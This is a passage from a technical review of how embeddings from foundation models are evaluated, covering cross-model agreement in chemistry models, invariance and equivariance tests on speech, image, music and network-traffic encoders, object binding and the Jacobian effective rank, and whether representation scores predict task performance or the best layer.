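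Agreement between foundation models is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between independent sources, because the models are not independent. Many learn from overlapping data scraped from the internet, and Koepke and colleagues consider this enough to explain the broad categories that models share. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers tend to build systems that resemble human reasoning, and that the available hardware favours certain designs. Either could make models alike without making them accurate. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the reported convergence reflects spurious correlations rather than a common reality.

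Chemistry and materials models provide a real example of agreement that may come from a shared weakness. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models whose inputs range from written chemical formulas to the three-dimensional positions of atoms. On materials similar to those in the training data, models that predicted energies more accurately had embeddings closer to those of the best model, UMA Medium. The embeddings of the poor models differed from one another, as Huh and colleagues had found for vision models.

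The researchers then gave the models structures from OMol25, a collection of molecules larger and more complex than those most of the models were trained on. One of their measures, information imbalance, finds where each structure's nearest neighbour in one space ranks among its neighbours in a second space. The average rank, multiplied by 2 and divided by the number of structures, is close to 0 if the first space predicts the second and close to 1 if they are unrelated. With 1,000 structures, an average rank of 50 gives 0.1.

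By this measure, nearly all the models agreed more on the unfamiliar molecules than on the familiar materials, although their predictions for the molecules were worse. Distance correlation, which compares all pairwise distances, gave the same result. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this agreement as a weakness and think the models agree because they all lack the same information. Models with the same training data had similar embeddings on the familiar materials, but on the unfamiliar molecules, models with the same architecture had similar embeddings, as if architecture had determined the result and training had contributed little.

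The finding holds only for measures of the whole space. A local measure, a version of CKA restricted to close neighbours, showed higher agreement on the familiar materials. The two results could both be true if the models arrange unfamiliar molecules in roughly the same way, perhaps by a simple property such as size, but differ in the details. However, the two collections contain different kinds of matter, so some of the difference may come from the molecules themselves and not from their being unfamiliar. Repeating the comparison with models trained on molecules would help to separate the two explanations.

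Edamadaka and colleagues nevertheless propose agreement with other strong models as a test of whether a model is general enough to count as a foundation model. Their main example is MACE-OFF, which predicts the energies of small molecules well but has embeddings unlike those of other strong models. They conclude that it has learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules. They also note that Orb V3, whose embeddings do resemble those of other strong models, performs much better on a broader set of chemical problems.

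That conclusion may be correct, but the agreement score doesn't establish it. MACE-OFF was trained on molecules, while most of the models it disagreed with were trained on materials, and the same study found that training data shape the embeddings more than architecture does. MACE-OFF could therefore differ from the others because its training was more relevant. The evidence for Orb V3 is its accuracy on the broader set of problems.

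## Do embeddings change when the input changes in ways that matter?

Most of the tests described so far use unaltered inputs. Others change one property of an input and measure how the embedding changes. Whether it should change depends on the property. An image search should return the same results after someone saves the query picture at a lower quality, but an ECG encoder should produce a different embedding when a wave doubles in height.

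### Invariance, equivariance and disentanglement

An encoder is invariant to a change in its input if the change doesn't affect the embedding. For example, an encoder that is invariant to compression would produce the same embedding for a photograph and a more compressed copy.

An encoder is equivariant to a change if the change moves the embedding in a predictable way. Formally, an encoder E is equivariant to a change T if there is a rule T′ such that, for every input x,

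E(T(x)) = T′(E(x))

If shifting the hue of any photograph by a given amount always adds the same list of numbers to its embedding, then T′ is that addition. Invariance is the special case in which T′ leaves the embedding unchanged.

An embedding is disentangled if it stores properties separately, so that changing one doesn't affect the others. For example, a probe for brightness would predict the same value before and after a hue shift.

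In the two-hospital example, suppose hospital B repeats an ill patient's recording on its own machine. The embedding moves from (1, −h) to (1, h), and the cosine similarity between the two is (1 − h²) / (1 + h²). This is 0.92 for h = 0.2 and −0.92 for h = 5, so only the encoder with h = 0.2 is close to invariant to the change of machine.

The other two properties don't distinguish the encoders. For any h, changing the machine adds (0, 2h) to every patient's embedding, so both encoders are perfectly equivariant. The disease coordinate doesn't change, so both are perfectly disentangled. Yet a probe trained on data where disease and hospital coincide fails on the second encoder.

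An encoder sometimes needs to be invariant to some changes and equivariant to others. *Reformulation-Contrastive Learning for Mixed Integer Programs* (2026) trains an encoder for optimisation problems. Rewriting the constraint 2x + 2y ≤ 6 as x + y ≤ 3 doesn't change the problem, so the embeddings of x and y should stay the same. Substituting a new variable for x should change the embedding predictably. On unfamiliar types of problem, looking up a substituted variable by its predicted new embedding worked much better than using its old embedding, which worked badly.

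### Four scores for each encoder

Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, measured these properties alongside ordinary probe performance, which they call informativeness. They altered the hue, saturation, brightness and compression of ImageNet photographs, and the speed, pitch, noise and echo of recorded speech. They scored each frozen encoder in four ways:

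1. Informativeness: how well a small probe predicts a property, such as average hue, from the embedding.
2. Equivariance: how well a probe predicts the size of a change from the embeddings before and after it. In a second version, the probe gets the first embedding and the size of the change, and predicts the second embedding.
3. Invariance: the cosine similarity between the embeddings before and after a change.
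4. Disentanglement: how much worse a probe for one property does after a change to another property.

The scores disagreed most clearly for two speech encoders, Whisper and HuBERT. They were the best two at predicting how fast someone was speaking, but adding echo barely changed Whisper's embeddings and changed HuBERT's considerably more. A user choosing between them by the probe alone would not see this difference.

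Among the image encoders, DINO did well at representing hue, saturation and brightness and at keeping them separate, but it was notably poor at revealing how far a hue had shifted. The supervised encoders, by contrast, did relatively better at revealing changes than at revealing the properties themselves. SimCLR was weak on hue and saturation, which is unsurprising because it is trained to ignore random recolouring.

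Anisotropy, the concentration of embeddings in few directions, can inflate the invariance score. If random pairs of inputs already have a cosine similarity of 0.95, a score of 0.96 after adding echo means that the echo moved the embedding almost as far as switching to a random recording would. Plachouras and colleagues compare encoders by raw similarity, so some of the apparent robustness may come from anisotropy. Reporting the similarity of random pairs beside each score would show whether it does.

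They also found that encoders with higher informativeness tended to do worse at the second equivariance test, predicting the new embedding. They suggest that embeddings which cluster by a property make it easier to read but change less smoothly. A simpler explanation is that when an encoder discards a property, the new embedding is easy to predict because changing the property doesn't change the embedding. An encoder that gave every input the same embedding would therefore get a perfect score.

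*Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation* (Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in music models. These models produce one embedding for timbre (the sound of the instrument) and another for structure, such as notes and tempo.

| Model | Numbers in the timbre embedding | Accuracy at naming the instrument | Similarity of predicted and actual embeddings after a change of instrument |
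|---|---|---|---|
| SS-VQ-VAE | 1,024 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| TS-DSAE | 16 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| AFTER | 6 | 0.28 | 0.77 |

The trade-off could be an effect of size, because the embeddings differ so much in length. It also nearly disappears in the other equivariance test, where the three models' errors were 0.029, 0.026 and 0.028.

The disentanglement test was more useful here. A probe on SS-VQ-VAE's structure embedding identified the root note of a chord with 0.40 accuracy. Adding the timbre embedding changed this accuracy by 0.32, although timbre should be unrelated to the root note. Someone using the model to make a piano melody sound like a flute would risk carrying over notes from the flute recording.

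Cosine similarity also doesn't show whether an encoder has lost information or only moved it to other coordinates. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, separate the two cases in the inner layers of image networks by finding weighted combinations of image positions whose activity before a change correlates with that of some combination after it. High correlations mean that the information survived (equivariance), and similar weights before and after mean that it stayed in place (invariance). Training a small ResNet on rotated, shifted and rescaled pictures raised equivariance in its deepest layers from about 0.45 to 0.62 and invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41, so an encoder can gain one property without giving up the other.

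### Four models of network traffic

The most complete application of such tests outside images and sound is in computer networking. Data travels in packets. Each packet has a header, with fields such as the packet's length, and usually a payload, which is the content itself. Most payloads are now encrypted. All the packets of one session between two machines form a flow, which network foundation models turn into an embedding for tasks such as detecting attacks.

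*Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues, 2025) examined four of these models. ET-BERT uses only the payloads of a flow's first five packets. YaTC and NetMamba arrange the headers and payloads of the first five packets like an image. netFound uses up to 60 packets, with headers, payloads and extra information such as timing. The researchers ran the models on five datasets, three from controlled settings and two from real internet links in California (CAIDA) and Tokyo (MAWI).

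They first measured anisotropy as the mean cosine similarity between the embeddings of different flows. It was 0.86 overall, ranging from 0.69 for netFound on two datasets to 0.99 for NetMamba on the two real links. In YaTC, one of the 192 coordinates accounted for between 0.19 and 0.27 of this similarity.

Next, Beltiukov and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the embeddings with standard measurements network engineers use, such as packet length and flow duration. CKA measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one space match those in another. netFound had the highest average, 0.143, followed by YaTC (0.093), NetMamba (0.066) and ET-BERT (0.029). All four averages look low, and the researchers conclude from ET-BERT's that payload embeddings can't reliably provide these measurements.

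The scores don't support that conclusion, because each one compares a single measurement with a whole embedding. Suppose an embedding consisted of 50 uncorrelated expert measurements with equal variance. A probe could recover each one perfectly, but the CKA with each would be only 1 / √50 = 0.14, almost exactly netFound's average. Real measurements are often correlated (mean and maximum packet length, for example), which would raise the CKA, but only a probe could show whether the information is missing.

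### What decorrelation gained

Beltiukov and colleagues then tested whether anisotropy is harmful. They transformed the frozen embeddings so that the coordinates were no longer correlated, trained a linear classifier on the transformed embeddings for 30 epochs, and compared its F1 with that of a classifier trained on the original embeddings.

| Gain in F1 | Crossmarket (mobile apps) | CIC-IDS2017 (attacks) | CIC-APT-IIoT24 (attacks) |
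|---|---|---|---|
| NetMamba | +0.350 | +0.112 | +0.033 |
| netFound | +0.064 | +0.001 | +0.053 |
| ET-BERT | +0.002 | +0.014 | +0.038 |
| YaTC | +0.025 | +0.002 | +0.001 |

The researchers highlight the gain of 0.35, which is large, but it is the best of twelve results. NetMamba gained much less on the other two datasets, and the other three models gained 0.02 on average. Anisotropy did not predict NetMamba's gains either. Its embeddings had a mean similarity of 0.98 on the dataset where it gained least and 0.93 on the one where it gained most.

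Even a large gain from decorrelation wouldn't show that the original embeddings lacked information. If decorrelation drops no directions, a fully trained linear classifier with no penalty on large weights would do equally well on both versions.

The classifier probably learns more slowly when the variances are uneven. When a least-squares probe trains by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the error in its weight along a direction with variance λ by 1 − 0.1λ. With the uneven variances used earlier, 9.7 and 0.1, the first error is almost zero after 30 steps, but 0.99³⁰ = 74% of the second remains. With equal variances of 2.5, less than 0.1% remains in any direction. An epoch contains many steps, which reduces the remaining error, but the variances of real embeddings can also differ by much more than 97 to 1.

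The experiment therefore shows that decorrelating embeddings takes little compute and sometimes helps a great deal, but not that less anisotropic models capture more information about networks. Training the raw classifier until it stopped improving would show how much of the 0.35 difference remains.

### Replacing headers and payloads

For the sensitivity test, Beltiukov and colleagues replaced parts of each flow in the CAIDA data with random valid values and measured the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings. The figures in brackets give the share of the model's input that the researchers replaced.

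| | YaTC | ET-BERT | netFound | NetMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different flows, unaltered | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Sequence and acknowledgement numbers | 0.61 (5%) | not used | 0.99 (22%) | 0.98 (5%) |
| Window size | 0.67 (2.5%) | not used | 0.99 (5%) | 0.99 (2.5%) |
| Time to live | 0.88 (0.6%) | not used | 0.98 (5%) | 0.99 (0.6%) |
| Payload | 0.18 (75%) | 0.48 (100%) | 0.99 (33%) | 0.62 (75%) |

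The other rows have to be read against the first. Beltiukov and colleagues count a model as stable if the embeddings of an altered flow and its original are more similar than those of two different flows. YaTC meets that standard when the "time to live" field changes, with a similarity of 0.88 against 0.87, but altering 0.6% of the input still moved the embedding nearly as far as swapping in another flow. NetMamba's 0.99 is uninformative for the same reason. Only netFound's embeddings were clearly stable.

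YaTC's response to sequence numbers could be good or bad. These numbers put packets in order, and Beltiukov and colleagues interpret the response as attention to the protocol's control signals. But each connection usually starts from an arbitrary number, so the numbers can also identify the connection. If packets from one connection are in both the training and test data, a classifier can use the numbers as a shortcut. *ProtoTab* (2026) cites reassessments in which the accuracy of representative traffic classifiers fell by more than 20 points when researchers controlled for such session-specific fields and for leakage between training and test data.

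The payload results are more worrying. Properly encrypted content looks random, so swapping it for another random-looking string should hardly change the embedding, yet YaTC's similarity fell to 0.18. *SoK* (2025), a review of traffic classifiers with its own experiments, tested models on encrypted payloads alone. ET-BERT's accuracy fell by 0.51, to 0.12, and YaTC's fell by 0.30, to 0.30. For these two models, then, encrypted payloads contribute little to correct classification but have a large effect on the embedding. This effect may also explain why ET-BERT's embeddings had an intrinsic dimension above 100 on every dataset, while the other models' stayed below 12. Beltiukov and colleagues attribute the high dimension to the randomness of encrypted data. If they are right, many of those dimensions contain only noise.

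The size of the effect may be misleading for two reasons. The test replaced 75% of YaTC's input but only 33% of netFound's, so the models didn't face the same change. The researchers also describe the CAIDA dataset as consisting of packet headers. If the payloads were blank, the test put random content where there had been none, which is a much bigger change than replacing one encrypted message with another. The test would be easy to repeat on a dataset with real payloads.

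The last experiment changed network conditions instead of the packets. Using an emulator, the researchers generated five sets of about 100 flows with different congestion-control rules, router queueing rules, and competing traffic. These conditions appear nowhere in a packet but affect its timing. A linear probe on netFound's embeddings detected a new queueing rule with an F1 of 0.93 and all three changes together with an F1 of 0.97. For the other models, no F1 exceeded 0.70.

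netFound's mean cosine similarity, meanwhile, had changed by only 11% of its usual range under the new queueing rule. A small change in similarity therefore doesn't mean that the encoder has missed something.

They also checked whether the effects of the three changes add up. In a well-disentangled space, adding the three separate shifts to the baseline embedding should give the embedding for all three changes at once. No model passed this test on both cosine similarity and distance, although netFound passed on distance.

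### Which shape is on the left?

A change in the order or position of parts is harder to detect than a change in a value, because the parts stay the same. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words. Binding means representing which property or position belongs to which object.

Chung and Kim tested binding in 26 vision encoders with very simple pictures. A query picture shows two different shapes side by side, for example a red circle on the left and a green square on the right. The encoder's embeddings then have to pick out the matching picture from four candidates:

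- the correct answer, with a circle on the left and a square on the right, in two new colours
- two pictures with the shapes swapped
- a picture with a circle on both sides

The choice is the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to the query. There were 500 trials, and random guessing would score 25%.

They compared these scores with measures of spread calculated on ImageNet photographs. The correlation with binding was 0.10 for the participation ratio (the effective number of directions the variance covers) divided by the number of coordinates, 0.11 for the share of variance outside the strongest direction, and 0.02 for spread measured only among an image's nearest neighbours. With 26 encoders, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.5, so a moderate relation is possible, but spread is not a good predictor of this ability.

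### The effective rank of the Jacobian

Chung and Kim's alternative measures how the embedding responds to small changes in the picture. The Jacobian of an encoder is a table with a row for each number in the embedding and a column for each number in the input. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes when that input changes slightly. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on give the strength of the response along independent directions. The Jacobian effective rank (JER) applies the formula of the participation ratio to them:

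JER = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

For a picture with only two pixels, x and y, an encoder that outputs (x, y) has singular values 1 and 1, so its JER is 2. One that outputs (3x, y) has singular values 3 and 1 and a JER of 16 / 10 = 1.6. One that outputs (x + y, x + y) has singular values 2 and 0 and a JER of 1. This last encoder responds only to total brightness, so making one pixel brighter and the other equally darker doesn't change its embedding.

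For real encoders, Chung and Kim estimated the singular values from 32 directions on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, which limits JER to at most 32, and averaged the results. JER had a correlation of 0.69 with binding. Calculating it takes 5 to 10 minutes per encoder on one graphics card, compared with a few seconds for the participation ratio and at least 44 minutes for an ImageNet probe.

| Encoder | Architecture | Participation ratio, as a share of coordinates | JER | Correct matches |
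|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | ResNet-50 | 0.11 | 28.8 | 44.6% |
| VICReg | ResNet-50 | 0.06 | 28.8 | 43.6% |
| SwAV | ResNet-50 | 0.08 | 29.9 | 34.0% |
| DINOv2, small | Transformer | 0.29 | 26.8 | 27.0% |
| MAE, base | Transformer | 0.00 | 27.9 | 18.2% |
| ConvNeXt, large | Convolutional | 0.12 | 14.1 | 16.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 0.14 | 20.8 | 13.8% |

They trace the differences to the training objectives. If training alters an input by a small random amount δ, the embedding changes by about Jδ, where J is the encoder's Jacobian. If δ varies equally in all directions, the covariance of these changes is proportional to JJᵀ. Barlow Twins and VICReg penalise correlations between the embedding's coordinates, which pushes the off-diagonal entries of JJᵀ towards zero. The penalty applies to the encoder (x + y, x + y), for which every entry of JJᵀ is 2, but not to (x, y),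 for which the off-diagonal entries are already zero. Most other objectives constrain the Jacobian only along a few directions, such as those that separate classes.

### How far the controls reach

Chung and Kim checked several other explanations for the correlation. Untrained versions of the 26 encoders had an average JER of 31, ranging from 23 to 32. Their JER was not significantly correlated with binding (−0.16), so the relation seems to arise during training. Accounting for embedding length left the correlation at 0.69, and accounting for the number of parameters lowered it to 0.54. Calculating JER on random noise instead of photographs gave a correlation of 0.62. Neither the measures of spread calculated on noise nor a CKA comparison of the encoders' embeddings predicted binding.

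The study did not control for architecture, and its three best encoders are its only ResNet-50s. Without those three, the correlation in the published scores falls to about 0.46 on photographs and 0.06 on noise. With 23 encoders, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.46 correlation is roughly 0.1 to 0.7.

SwAV is also hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation. It has the highest JER of all, yet its training groups images into clusters and doesn't penalise correlations between coordinates. It does share the ResNet-50 architecture with Barlow Twins and VICReg. Convolution alone can't explain the high scores, because the two ConvNeXt encoders are also convolutional and have low scores. Testing a transformer trained with VICReg's objective and a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary labels would help to separate the effects of the objective and the architecture.

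The binding scores are also oddly low. Of the 26 encoders, 21 scored below 25%, and 18 scored lower than guessing would plausibly produce in 500 trials. An encoder with no binding should score around chance, so something made these encoders pick wrong answers more often than guessing would. The cause may be colour. The correct answer never shares a colour with the query, but the published procedure doesn't rule out shared colours in the wrong answers. If some wrong answers did reuse the query's colours, encoders that respond strongly to colour would pick them. JER may then partly predict how strongly an encoder is biased towards wrong answers.

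Chance is arguably also higher than 25%. An encoder that represents which shapes are present, but not where they are, could score 33% by ruling out the picture with two circles and choosing at random among the other three. SwAV's 34.0% and the best DINOv2 encoder's 30.2% are consistent with that. Only Barlow Twins and VICReg clearly scored above 33%.

A control task supports the same conclusion. It tested whether embeddings could be used to tell if two pictures had the same arrangement of shapes. Half the pairs matched, about a quarter contained a swap, and about a quarter contained a new shape. Five encoders, including all three ResNets, scored exactly 75.0%, which is what an encoder would score if it detected new shapes but missed swaps.

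### Captions with one detail wrong

The check on natural images avoids both the mixture of architectures and the artificial shapes. SugarCrepe is a benchmark of 7,511 trials. Each has a photograph, a correct caption, and a caption with something added, replaced or swapped. Chung and Kim tested 13 versions of CLIP, which gives pictures and texts embeddings in the same space. In each trial, the model chooses the caption whose embedding is more similar to the photograph's. All 13 versions were transformers trained with the same objective on different data.

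JER had a correlation of 0.69 with the SugarCrepe score, and ImageNet accuracy had one of 0.67. When the researchers controlled for model size and the other predictor, JER's correlation was 0.70, while that of ImageNet accuracy fell to 0.34 and was no longer significant.

This is the best evidence that JER provides information that accuracy doesn't, though with 13 related models the confidence interval for the first figure is about 0.2 to 0.9. SugarCrepe also includes trials where a caption mentions an extra object, which a model can detect without binding.

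Chung and Kim say that JER isn't a universal measure of quality, and that measures of spread remain informative for tasks such as classification. JER can't be universal because it measures how evenly an encoder responds to changes, whether or not they matter. In the two-hospital example, suppose the input consists of a disease signal and a machine signal, and the encoder multiplies only the machine signal by h. The singular values are 1 and h, so JER is (1 + h)² / (1 + h²). This is 1.38 both when the encoder shrinks the machine signal (h = 0.2) and when it amplifies it (h = 5).

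### Binding that cosine similarity misses

Chung and Kim compared embeddings by similarity alone, without training any probes. A low score on their task therefore doesn't mean that an encoder's embeddings lack information about which shape is where. Direct evidence from CLIP shows that similarity and probes can lead to opposite conclusions.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, gave CLIP pictures of coloured objects, each with one correct caption and one with the colours swapped. On a set of simple shapes, CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. They then trained linear probes on the picture embeddings to predict the colour of a particular object in a two-object scene. On combinations of colour and object that were not in the training data, the probes were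 right 96% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing.

A probe might manage this without any binding, so they also trained an encoder to recognise colours and objects without linking them. Probes on that encoder reached 66%, well above 12% but well below 96%. A single linear transformation of the text embeddings then improved CLIP's choice of captions. The information had been in both sets of embeddings, but the comparison between them didn't use it.

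Probes can also reverse the ranking of encoders. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell whether two small patches of a photograph belong to the same object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The best probe reached 90.2% on a DINOv2 encoder, 82.9% on CLIP and only 76.3% on MAE. Yet MAE scored higher than CLIP on the shape-matching task and also has a higher JER. The tasks differ, since one uses patches and the other whole pictures, but neither score measures "binding" in general.

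The patch probe multiplies pairs of coordinates, which makes it more flexible than a linear probe. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) warns that a flexible enough probe can find structure that the embeddings don't make readily available. So it repeats each measurement with three kinds of probe and with plain similarity, and reports which results hold for all of them.

Negation in text is a similar case. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) compared the text embeddings of phrases such as "a dog" and "not a dog" in a vision-language model. Adding "not" moved the embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts (the shifts had an average cosine similarity of 0.62), so the encoder is roughly equivariant to negation. But if both embeddings have the same length, their cosine similarity is still 1 − 0.31² / 2 = 0.95. A picture search for "not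 a dog" therefore uses almost the same text embedding as a search for "a dog".

*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that training an encoder to separate sentences that differ only by such edits made it worse at general search. The paper considers negation, swapping the subject and object, and attaching an adjective to the wrong noun. Confusing a sentence with its negation is acceptable in many search systems, which only have to find texts on the right topic, but not in a program that checks whether two contract clauses mean the same thing.

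## Do representation scores predict performance on real tasks?

If a score calculated from embeddings ranks encoders exactly as a probe's accuracy does, it can replace the probe with less compute, but it can't reveal anything the probe would miss. If the two rankings differ, the score may capture something that accuracy leaves out, or it may just be a poor score. Researchers can't tell which from accuracy alone, so they have to check the score against another outcome, such as whether the encoders fail at a new hospital.

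The evidence a score needs therefore depends on its use. Someone choosing a model needs a score that ranks different encoders correctly for their task. Someone choosing a layer needs a score that shows which layer of a given model to take the embeddings from. Someone who wants a warning of failure needs a score that is poor for encoders that will fail later, although their accuracy looks fine now.

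Most of the studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether a score can replace a probe for choosing a model or a layer, and they use task performance as the outcome. Replacing the probe can't save much computation, because most of the computation goes into running the encoder, which the score also requires. The main benefit therefore has to be needing fewer labeled examples.

### When the score and the task use the same rule

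The highest correlations come from *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 text encoders on five MTEB tasks with paired texts, such as a sentence and its translation or a question and its answer. Its main score, neighbour overlap, measures how much the 10 nearest neighbours of one text overlap with those of its partner.

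Their second score measures whether the embeddings of paired texts differ along only a few directions. They used independent component analysis to rewrite the embeddings as 32 coordinates that vary as independently as possible, then measured how unevenly the differences were spread over those coordinates. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the encoders' results on the task.

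| Task | Neighbour overlap | Concentration of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Finding translations, 10 languages | 0.89 to 0.97 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Finding answers, 12 languages other than English | 0.86 to 0.95 | −0.16 to 0.76 |
| Finding answers, English | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Answering science questions, English | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Rating summaries, English | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Recognising contradictions, 4 languages | −0.23 to 0.39 | 0.41 to 0.71 |

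The translation result follows partly from how the score and the task are defined. The task is to find the sentence in the other language whose embedding is nearest. If an encoder gives a sentence and its translation the same embedding, the two have the same neighbours and the search succeeds. As the two embeddings move apart, they tend to share fewer neighbours and the search tends to fail more often. The score also requires the same embeddings and correct pairs as the task, so computing it takes no less work than running the task on those pairs.

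On the contradiction task, however, neighbour overlap predicts little, because an encoder does well by placing contradictory texts far apart. The other score predicts performance somewhat better, but apparently for a different reason than on translations. When Myntti and colleagues shuffled the pairs, its correlation with performance on Greek translations fell from 0.90 to 0.22, so it had depended on the correct pairing. On English contradictions, the correlation barely changed (0.41 and 0.44). The contradiction figures are rough because the task has only 90 pairs per language.

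The choice of encoders also raises the correlation. Some of the 25 are multilingual and others handle only English, and an English-only encoder will do badly at finding Finnish translations. A user could predict that from the model's documentation. On English answers, where English-only encoders have no such handicap, the correlation is only 0.62, and with 18 encoders its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.85. But the correlation is 0.89 on the English science questions, so language coverage isn't the whole explanation.

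Other comparisons support the suspicion that results are inflated when the score and the task share a rule. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compared ways of predicting how well two models will work together. Neighbour overlap was a much better predictor than CKA of how well the models could match photographs to captions (0.82 against 0.34), a task that is itself a search for neighbours. The gap was smaller for predicting how much ability survives merging two models into one (0.42 against 0.25).

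Arputharaj and colleagues kept the embeddings of their 260 vision models fixed and changed only the probe. On the CIFAR-100 images, a measure of how tightly the embeddings bunch together on the sphere had a correlation of −0.18 with the accuracy of a linear probe and −0.53 with that of a k-NN probe. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value had a correlation of 0.33 with linear-probe accuracy but only 0.04 with k-NN accuracy. They attribute the higher correlation to the method they used to fit the linear probe, which is sensitive to that ratio. A score can therefore predict accuracy because of how the probe was fitted rather than how good the embeddings are.

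### Scores that use the labels

In *EmmaEmb*, Rissom, Škrhák and colleagues (2026) ranked protein language models, which encode amino-acid sequences, by k-NN label agreement. This score requires the same labels as a probe, so it saves only the training of a classifier. To their credit, they calculated the score on one set of proteins and compared it with the performance of trained classifiers on another.

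Rissom and colleagues compared four encoders on four tasks, such as predicting where in the cell a protein is found. On that task, ProtT5 had the best representation score and the highest classifier accuracy (64.9%), while ProstT5 had the worst score and the lowest accuracy (57.3%). They report that the rankings also agreed on the other three tasks, but only with cosine distance and after subtracting the average embedding.

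The subtraction addresses a problem found in one dataset, where a few items appeared among the nearest neighbours of many others. This makes any neighbour-based score unreliable. After the subtraction, an index of the problem for the encoder ESM-2 fell from 0.96 to 0.49. Rissom and colleagues recommend running such checks before looking at any task results, to avoid simply picking the settings that work.

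Still, four encoders can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two rankings can match by chance, and the agreement isn't complete. On the task of identifying which parts of a protein bind to other molecules, ESM-2 had the worst classifier results. Its representation score also ranked last when k was large, but first when k was small. Several of the performance differences between encoders were also tiny, such as 33.7% against 33.4%.

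A score computed only from embeddings has the same value for every task on the same inputs, a problem that using labels does solve. With the h = 5 encoder from the two-hospital example, a 1-NN probe on the four recordings gets every hospital right and every diagnosis wrong, but a label-free score is the same for both tasks. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that CKA, RSA and similar measures have a related limit. Without further assumptions, they can't determine how well training on one task will transfer to another. When its experiment kept a language model's prompts fixed and changed only the words that stood for the labels, the transfer changed even though the embeddings stayed identical.

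### Model size as a rival explanation

Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, avoided both labels and pairs. They ran 25 text encoders on the texts of 30 MTEB tasks and measured how the embeddings changed from layer to layer. Their best score compares the input layer with the last one. It takes the r main directions of the embeddings in each layer, where r is the number needed to cover 95% of the variance in the last layer, and finds the angles θ between the two sets:

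score = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θᵣ²)

Across the 30 tasks, its rank correlation with the encoders' results averaged 0.64. The average was 0.58 for a score of how stable neighbourhoods are in the late layers, and 0.52 for a score of how early the layers resemble the last. These correlations are lower than those for neighbour overlap but arguably more impressive, because the angles between layers need not be related to performance on search or classification.

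A correlation of 0.64 is enough to separate weak encoders from strong ones. If scores and task results both follow bell curves, the scores would put about 73% of pairs of encoders in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores are much less useful for choosing from a shortlist of similar encoders. If the results on the shortlist varied only a third as much as those of the full set, the correlation would fall to about 0.27. Jiang and colleagues measured agreement over the whole ranking and left picking the best few encoders to later work.

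The main results also don't control for model size, so a score could be high simply because the model is big. Larger models tend to have longer embeddings, which leave room for a larger r, and the score grows with r even when the angles stay the same. If every angle is 1 radian, the score is 10 when r = 100 and 20 when r = 400.

Size alone is a strong competitor. In the list of encoders that Myntti and colleagues give, 22 have a published number of parameters. That number has a rank correlation of about 0.82 with the encoders' average on the multilingual MTEB leaderboard, and looking it up takes no computation at all. (Many of the small encoders in the list know only English, which exaggerates the effect.)

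Other studies have controlled for model size, and some scores still correlate with performance. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tested how well the abilities of 21 language models transfer between languages. Holding the number of parameters constant lowered one score's correlation with transfer from 0.90 to 0.85 and left another's almost unchanged at 0.84.

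*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.75 between the effective dimension of a network's output and its accuracy, again with the number of parameters held constant. Holding parameter count constant does not hold embedding length constant, so this result may be compatible with the earlier finding that RankMe's advantage across vision models mostly vanished after dividing by embedding length. A study would have to control for both to resolve the apparent conflict.

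Even a score that predicts performance after these controls can fail to do so within a single family of models. A third score in the multilingual comparison had a correlation of 0.46 with transfer across all 21 models, but within three of the four families the correlations were −0.90, −0.70 and −0.50. Someone using it to choose between versions of the same model would usually have chosen the worse one.

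A fair test would compare each score with a prediction from facts anyone can look up. *To Align or Not To Align* made this comparison, basing its predictions on the models' family, size and training method, and on the task. These predictions could beat the score when the test cases resembled the cases used to fit them. They were less accurate for unfamiliar models, and their correlation with the results turned negative when the fitting data excluded a whole type of model training. A representation score may therefore be most useful for an encoder unlike any already tested.

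### Choosing a layer

Most users take embeddings from a model's last layer, which is often a mistake with language models. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, on 32 MTEB tasks. A middle layer nearly always did better than the last, by an average of 2% to 16% depending on the model. They suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the model's training task, such as predicting the next word.

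The problem depends on how a model is trained. Four of the five vision models tested did best at the last layer. The exception was AIM, which is trained to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* likewise found, for several kinds of data, that task-relevant information doesn't increase steadily with depth.

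Someone who knew the test results for every layer could get the gain of 2% to 16% by choosing the best layer. Getting the same gain without labels would require a score that identifies that layer. Skean and colleagues compared their measures with task results layer by layer for one model, Pythia-410M, and found that all the measures were strongly related to the results.

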